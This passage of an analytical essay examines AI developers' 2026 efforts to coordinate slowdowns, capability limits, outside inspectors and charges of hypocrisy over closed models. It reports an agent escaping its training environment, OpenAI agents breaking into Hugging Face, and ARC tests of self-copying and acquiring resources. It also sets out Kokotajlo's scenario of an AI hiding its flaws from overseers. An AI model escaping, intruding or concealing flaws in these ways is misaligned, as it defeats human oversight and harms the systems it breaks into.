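| **Google, including DeepMind** | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but senior people signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, several of Anthropic's founders and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording. SpaceX, which had taken over Musk's AI company, was conspicuously absent. Willison counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

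Because of the letter, a researcher who privately favours slowing down now knows that hundreds of people at rival companies do too. Askell and colleagues had thought that common knowledge of such shared worries could be critical for starting cooperation. But the signers gave up very little by signing, and employees don't decide when their company trains its next model.

The letter was also deliberately vague. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks" because he suspected the public would take it to refer to models that escape from test environments, while many signatories meant machines that displace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it as the way to get so many signatures. That is probably the right approach for a letter,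 but it would be a bad one for the agreement the signatories called for, because developers can't punish a breach if they disagree about what they promised.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or to produce later. One of the OpenAI signatories mentioned this as a difficulty. In September Altman argued that companies should not use the law as an excuse. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he wrote that they didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before giving the public more assurance about safety. International coordination was the one area where he thought they clearly needed the government.

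### Slowing down separately

Altman was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that capabilities had been advancing so fast since the summer that work on preventing harm could no longer keep up. Amodei wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly until that work caught up. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He added that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a piece of work is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. The industry's earlier safety policies had focused on finished models.

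Both companies then paused or delayed training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

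This is the best evidence that closed developers sometimes use a lead for safety, but it falls well short of an agreement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. Both companies also had their own reasons to stop. OpenAI had lost control of an agent, and Anthropic was partly protecting its weights from theft, so a developer that cared only about its own survival might have done the same.

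Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay because, as the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the public never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October, when it filed to sell shares, that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic really did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the delay.

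Anthropic, meanwhile, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It now sells the highest-ranked model in the world. Some people had expected Anthropic to avoid this competition. The 2024 post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recalls that Amodei had given the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made a firm public commitment to this.

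The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's work has sped up. METR, which Anthropic had allowed to study its internal data and interview its staff, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The delay affects only one stage of training. But even if it stopped all work for six weeks, and the doubled speed applied to all of that work, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed, 77% more than a full year at that speed.

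Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. His reason is that one company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. The article also notes that he described Anthropic's own measures as experiments and not permanent commitments.

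Two critics of the second essay doubted, for different reasons, that such restraint would be enough. Amodei has long described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it pushes its rivals to adopt careful practices by showing that a company can succeed with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepted that this happens but objected that it requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which makes the others race harder too. A company could set the same example without being in the lead.

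Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI development at the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, even perfect cooperation among American companies would use up the whole lead and leave most of the safety work undone. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei's plan seems to assume, cooperation among the companies could be very valuable. Neither Lifland nor Amodei has much evidence about how long the work will take.

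### A limit on capability

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not be left behind.

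To share a limit, developers need a common measure of capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word before seeing the actual one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the passage. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

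Unlike an ordinary test, the measure doesn't top out when models get every question right, and a developer can calculate it before the model becomes a product. OpenAI published its figures although they were commercially sensitive, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did so on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks. That stage can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer could keep to the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

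Kaplan's objection is strong if perplexity is the only measure. Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but developers could also disagree about each added evaluation. As Constantin noted, they also didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. An agreement needs those terms to be more than a statement of good intentions. Still, two rivals published sensitive figures within two weeks of each other and argued in public about how to restrain themselves, which required more of them than endorsing the July letter had.

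### The danger of training in secret

If closed developers help one another, the public may not find out until much later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks such secrecy is dangerous in itself. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, he guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expected the gap to grow as AI approached human level, because companies would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and being shut down.

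Kokotajlo predicted that only a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the world's most powerful systems could be trusted, and that a similarly small number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts for fear of leaks. He expected the White House to be among the few who knew about the systems, because a president who had approved the secrecy would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

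The danger is that an AI system might have goals that lead it to stop people from noticing its flaws, whereas most flaws remain until somebody finds and fixes them. If the system is more capable than those people and has wide access to the company's computers, one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought a small, hurried group with every reason to believe its own work was sound would probably miss such a failure. If the group did succeed, it would control systems powerful enough to help it take over the government.

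Kokotajlo used to think the opposite. Like Alexander in 2015, he had believed that openness would intensify the race and hand victory to whoever cut the most corners. He gave several reasons for changing his mind:

- The race was happening anyway. He had thought that announcing a milestone would make rivals speed up, but now expected them to go about as fast as they could regardless.
- Secrecy would fail against the people it was meant for. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expected China's government to learn about American AI in the same way.
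- He had trusted too much in good people getting there first. He now thought that even they would be tempted to abuse so much power.

He had also not distinguished between kinds of openness. He still wanted to keep the weights away from terrorists, but he wanted the public to know what the newest systems could do, and outside scientists to be able to study them and criticise the company's safety case. Under his proposals, companies would publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they used internally. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

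Events since then mostly support Kokotajlo. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a model that the public didn't know about, after OpenAI's staff had explained away several warnings. Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026 and announced it in April, a shorter delay than he guessed but still long enough to matter. When companies did disclose alarming things that summer, the disclosures created pressure to slow down. Axios credits such disclosures with much of the momentum behind the July letter.

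His first reason, that developers were already going as fast as they could, has held up less well, because developers paused in the autumn. If they can choose to slow down, news of a rival's breakthrough might also persuade them to speed up, which was his original worry. He admitted that his proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

One reader doubted that publicity would do much about the concentration of power. The reader argued that somebody still has to decide what goals the most powerful systems will have, and that if the public learned of them, the most likely result was that the president would take over from the company. There is no reliable way to find out what humanity as a whole wants and build that in. This is a serious objection to the idea that transparency leads to democratic control. It doesn't affect Kokotajlo's other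 argument, because a thousand outside researchers are more likely than a few dozen insiders to notice a system that is hiding something, whoever ends up in charge.

### Letting inspectors in

Companies have started to respond to concerns about secrecy by letting outsiders test their models, which doesn't require publishing anything competitors could use. This testing has improved a lot in two years. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the UK's AI safety institute seems to have tested it much as a customer would, with its refusals in place. An evaluator who can't remove the refusals may miss a dangerous ability that users later discover. Google DeepMind had already let its outside testers turn the safety filters down or off.

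In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, which METR could not do when it reviewed the tests of gpt-oss. But OpenAI sets the scope of each assessment with them, and it can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

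This access allowed METR to estimate that Anthropic's work had doubled in speed. Outsiders can see when a company releases models, but not how quickly its internal models are improving or how much of the improvement is due to AI. Such a figure does little to help competitors build anything, but it may be the most useful information the company has for a government judging whether it has months or years to prepare.

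The inspectors are still there at the company's invitation, and the company can choose whom to invite. Six people among more than 5,000 employees also can't watch everything, and Kokotajlo had asked for thousands of researchers. Amodei would remove the company's choice by requiring every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators, much as banks have to accept supervisors. He would also let regulators block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

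Inspectors might also help the companies trust one another, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could tell each whether the other was keeping to a shared limit without revealing how either trains its models. The two companies would first have to agree on a limit and allow METR to report their compliance to each other.

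## The charge of hypocrisy

Critics call the closed developers hypocrites because they think the developers' warnings about AI suit their business too well. Anthropic, for example, warns that AI could endanger humanity, and it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from AI, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares. Nobody can measure the company's motive for keeping its models closed.

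Critics who accuse closed AI companies of hypocrisy make three different charges, and a company could be guilty of one without the others. Some think safety was an excuse for keeping valuable secrets. Some think the companies want rules that would hurt their open competitors. Others think a company that believed its own warnings would slow down.

### Safety as an excuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results and safety problems at length. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware and computing power OpenAI used, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and did not say which mattered more. In a manifesto a month earlier, according to Chatham House, OpenAI wrote that it had been wrong about openness and presented its new approach as a way to "safely share access".

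The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He told Kahn (2023), for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that OpenAI kept quiet mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". A few weeks later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), the lecturer Ravi Belani asked him whether OpenAI had become closed because of safety or because it needed cash from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that the models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that AI was in "the competitive phase".

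These remarks are the best evidence for the charge. In his 2016 email, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to advanced AI. By his own account, OpenAI became closed before that argument applied. But he told three interviewers in two months that the main reason was competition, so he can hardly have been using safety as a cover story. The February manifesto is more awkward for OpenAI because it gave safety more prominence than the company's chief scientist did.

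OpenAI may also have withheld details of its training data because a company that doesn't describe its data is harder to sue. Artists and photographers were suing AI companies over training data. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever said that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

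The secrecy also had a drawback for safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI pointed out that people can't judge where a model will fail if they don't know what its developer trained it on. Sutskever agreed that it would be good if more people studied the models, and said OpenAI gave some academics access. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that companies shouldn't be the ones to decide.

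#### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued over OpenAI's change of course in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. In closing arguments in May 2026, Musk's lawyer said the two had enriched themselves while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that nobody had produced evidence of any conditions on Musk's donations, and that Musk had taken part in early discussions about a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI also said Musk was suing to help his own AI company, xAI, and had himself done what he complained of.

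On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) stresses in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it as the court's own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

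The verdict didn't decide the merits, so neither side can cite it as proof of whether OpenAI kept its promises. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about the terms on which Musk gave $38 million. It would have done little to show whether publishing GPT-4 was dangerous.

### Rules that hurt open competitors

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that was damaging start-ups. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, an investor, defended Anthropic. When Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter in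 July 2026, Sacks warned that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source", according to The Next Web. The investor Bill Gurley wrote, more mildly, that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy.

Anthropic does have a commercial motive. It has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, though Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the spending. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios for *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

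However, a motive doesn't refute an argument. Drug companies profit when the police seize counterfeit pills, but the pills may still be poisonous. The charge of regulatory capture needs evidence that Anthropic asks for rules that burden its competitors more than itself and do little for the public.

#### The lobbying record

Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023. In the same quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, compared with $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.15 million for Nvidia, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). (Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the comparison is rough.)

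The companies do lobby about open weights. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists rules on publishing model parameters among the industry's main subjects. But lobbying disclosures show which subjects a company raised, not which side it took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter. For the third quarter, UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* highlights children's online safety, chip exports, data centres' electricity costs and President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". None of that amounts to a campaign against open weights, and supporters of openness also spend heavily on lobbying. Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023,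 the year it published Llama 2, and still led the big technology companies in lobbying spending at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

#### Who would bear the cost

Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that the measures Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in July favour whoever already owns the computing power. This is true of chip controls, which hold back the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. But Amodei also opposed the proposed ban on American businesses using those models, even though it would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. He wrote on Anthropic's website that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal".

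Anthropic also supports rules that would bind it. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. The bill also let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

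This reply to Sacks is good but incomplete, because a rule that binds every company can still favour the largest. If testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the year to September 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Amodei would exempt less capable models, which helps most small companies but not one with a very capable open-weight model. The public reports and the threat of lawsuits are harder to explain as self-interest, because a company with more customers and more money has more to lose from both.

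#### Distillation and pirated books

Anthropic objects to distillation, in which Chinese developers train models on Claude's answers, but it has itself settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics call the company an awkward messenger. They have a point about property, since a company with that history is badly placed to lecture others about taking work without permission, although it can answer that it has paid and the distillers haven't. Anthropic's safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That argument doesn't depend on who owns the work, so the company's history with pirated books doesn't weaken it.

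The Next Web found a more serious inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable and Mythos in June, Anthropic objected that other models had the same abilities. Supporters of open weights make the same objection to restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic can answer that it wanted to keep selling a model it could monitor, which is quite different from giving one away. The article calls this answer coherent but "extremely convenient". The answer holds for a model stronger than any the public can download. For a weaker one, Anthropic's opponents can argue that if similar models elsewhere made it pointless to withdraw Fable, they also make it fairly pointless to withhold an open model that adds nothing new.

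#### Which came first

Krikorian says the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap. Yet he traces the dispute itself to 2023, when Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Much less money was at stake then. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, so even in 2024 it was below $0.4 billion.

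Amodei therefore can't have adopted his view in response to the cheap Chinese models of 2026. But Anthropic was already a closed developer in 2023, so his view has never been against his company's interests, and nobody knows whether he would keep it if it were. Alexander and Bostrom made the same argument in 2015 and 2016, when neither had a model to sell, which is better evidence that it is more than a sales pitch.

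### Warning and racing

The third accusation is that the closed companies don't act as if they were frightened. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI worried that the model would make other developers race, and it recruited forecasters with good records to predict the effect. According to its report, the forecasters expected less racing if the company waited another six months and announced the model more quietly. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 without the extra delay.

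Anthropic's prospectus is open to the same complaint. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, a prospect that worried the signers of the July letter, including Amodei.

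A long pause would be very expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. It would have no such models to sell after six months without a release.

The warnings in the prospectus don't prove that Anthropic believes them, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings also don't fit the accusation of fear-mongering very well, since frightened investors pay less for shares. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If so, investors got a calmer account than Congress did, which is a fair criticism of the company.

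A developer can be frightened of AI and still race to build it. It may prefer that everyone hold back but race if it expects its rivals to, as in the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues described.

So a frightened developer that doesn't trust its rivals would race, but so would one that isn't frightened. They differ in what they do when an agreement is on offer. The frightened one should want the agreement, help make it enforceable and let inspectors check its compliance. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing and embedded evaluators fits this, as does both companies' publication of figures that might help set a limit. However, a company can safely support an agreement that it expects never to happen. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November is better evidence because no agreement was in place.

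### Who profits from openness

The companies that praise openness also have a commercial interest in it. Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia needs many small builders, who will need chips everywhere, whereas a few closed developers would need them in only a few places. A business that stops paying for a closed model can spend the money on hardware to run a free one. In Nvidia's open-weights letter, the signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which Nvidia sells.

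Nvidia also has a direct interest in defeating Amodei's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China. Bloomberg Government reports that the company recently won the Trump administration's approval for such sales and that lawmakers dropped a measure that would have limited them. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae.

Many of the other signatories rent out computers or build products on other people's models, and free models help both kinds of business. Google and Amazon signed although they own shares in Anthropic. They also sell it computing power and resell its models, so they can profit whichever side wins. Andreessen Horowitz also signed, and it invests in start-ups that would prefer free models to paying for Claude. But the signatories also include EleutherAI, a non-profit whose researchers were publishing models before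 there was much money in it.

Meta's free Llama models undercut its closed competitors and cost its advertising business nothing. Meta became less keen on openness when it had expensive models of its own to sell. In China, Zhipu's shares rose 33% after it released GLM-5.2 during the Fable shutdown, according to The Next Web.

OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. It sells closed models and publishes a few open ones. It also signed a letter defending distillation, although it has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because the signatories leave room for action against unlawful copying. But the letter is vague enough that a company could sign it without giving up anything.

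These interests don't make the letter wrong. Defenders may well need good models that they can run themselves, as Hugging Face did in July, even if Nvidia sells them the chips. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's argument because of Anthropic's revenue has to dismiss Nvidia's for the same reason, along with most of what the industry has said on the subject.

### When closure is profitable

In the original payoff table, a developer loses something by keeping its weights private. Suppose instead that each developer earns 2 extra points whenever it keeps them private, because it can sell access. The first number in each cell is again A's payoff and the second is B's.

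| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2 to A, while releasing is still worth 3*p* + 1. Whatever B does, A now does better by holding back, and the same is true for B. This removes the dilemma, so neither developer needs to trust the other or care about the public to have a reason to hold back.

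More generally, if the extra profit from closure is *b*, holding back is worth 3*p* + *b*. A selfish developer releases when *b* is below 1 and holds back when it is above 1. For OpenAI, *b* probably rose above 1 between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

An onlooker can learn about a developer's character from its release decision only when *b* is below 1. Suppose 40% of developers are conscientious and keep their models closed regardless of profit, while the other 60% choose whatever is most profitable. When *b* is below 1, only the conscientious developers keep their models closed, so an onlooker can infer that a closed developer is conscientious. When *b* is above 1, every developer keeps its models closed, and the chance that a closed developer is conscientious is still 40%.

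Keeping a model closed for profit may do as much good as keeping it closed for the public's sake, since criminals can't download a dangerous model in either case. But the profit motive is reliable only while closure is profitable. Better free models reduce what a company can charge for access, which lowers *b*. A developer that falls far enough behind may then make more money by publishing its model, however dangerous it is. Profiting from closure also gives a developer no reason to hold back in other ways, such as by training more slowly.

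### Telling motives apart

To learn about a company's motives, one has to look at cases where safety and profit conflict. For example, a company might turn down sales, support a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, or share safety work that rivals can use or that makes it look bad. The table applies this test to both sides.

| Case | Cost to the company | Possible benefit to the company |
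|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI withholds GPT-4's methods** | Criticism from researchers | Rivals find it harder to copy |
| **OpenAI works on GPT-4 for six months before release** | Six months of sales | A better product |
| **Anthropic resists some military uses of Claude** | The Pentagon blacklists it | Goodwill among staff and customers |
| **Anthropic backs the stricter Massachusetts bill** | Regular tests, public reports, possible lawsuits | Smaller rivals bear similar testing costs |
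| **Anthropic publishes its models' bad behaviour** | Embarrassment, and help for rivals | A reputation for honesty |
| **Meta gives away Llama** | Sales of access | Pressure on closed rivals |
| **Moonshot leaves hacking data out of its public model** | A lower score on a security test | Less blame for attacks |

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in its dispute with the Pentagon. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a bitter fight over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute may have won Anthropic some admirers, but few companies would make an enemy of the Defense Department for publicity. The episode shows that Anthropic will give up money for a principle. It tells us less about Anthropic's motives on open weights, because a company that is sincere about weapons can still act out of self-interest toward its competitors.

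Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that the company spent its six months of work on GPT-4 making the model both safer and easier to use. A company that cared only about sales might have spent part of that time the same way, so the work is less clearly a sacrifice than it looks.

OpenAI did moderately well at sharing its safety work on GPT-4. Its report includes examples of the model's dangerous answers, and the company promised to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on what to disclose. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. But the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not see the final version, so OpenAI withheld the access most likely to produce unfavorable results.

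Moonshot made its public model worse at hacking although nobody required it to, and so passed a small test of sincerity that most open developers haven't taken. Nvidia has not faced a comparable choice over open weights, because it can expect to sell more chips as more open-weight models are released.

If a developer keeps its models closed only to prevent misuse, it has little reason to withhold an old one that is weaker than what people can already download. In AISI's hacking tests, the open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with some older Claude models, yet Anthropic keeps the weights of its old models private too. It might have good reasons, since the old weights could reveal design choices that would help rivals catch up, and a model that is no longer remarkable at hacking might still contain more knowledge of biology than the open ones. A closed developer could publish its outdated models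 at little risk after checking for such dangers. It would give up some revenue and a few secrets, but its claim to keep its other models closed for safety would be much more credible.
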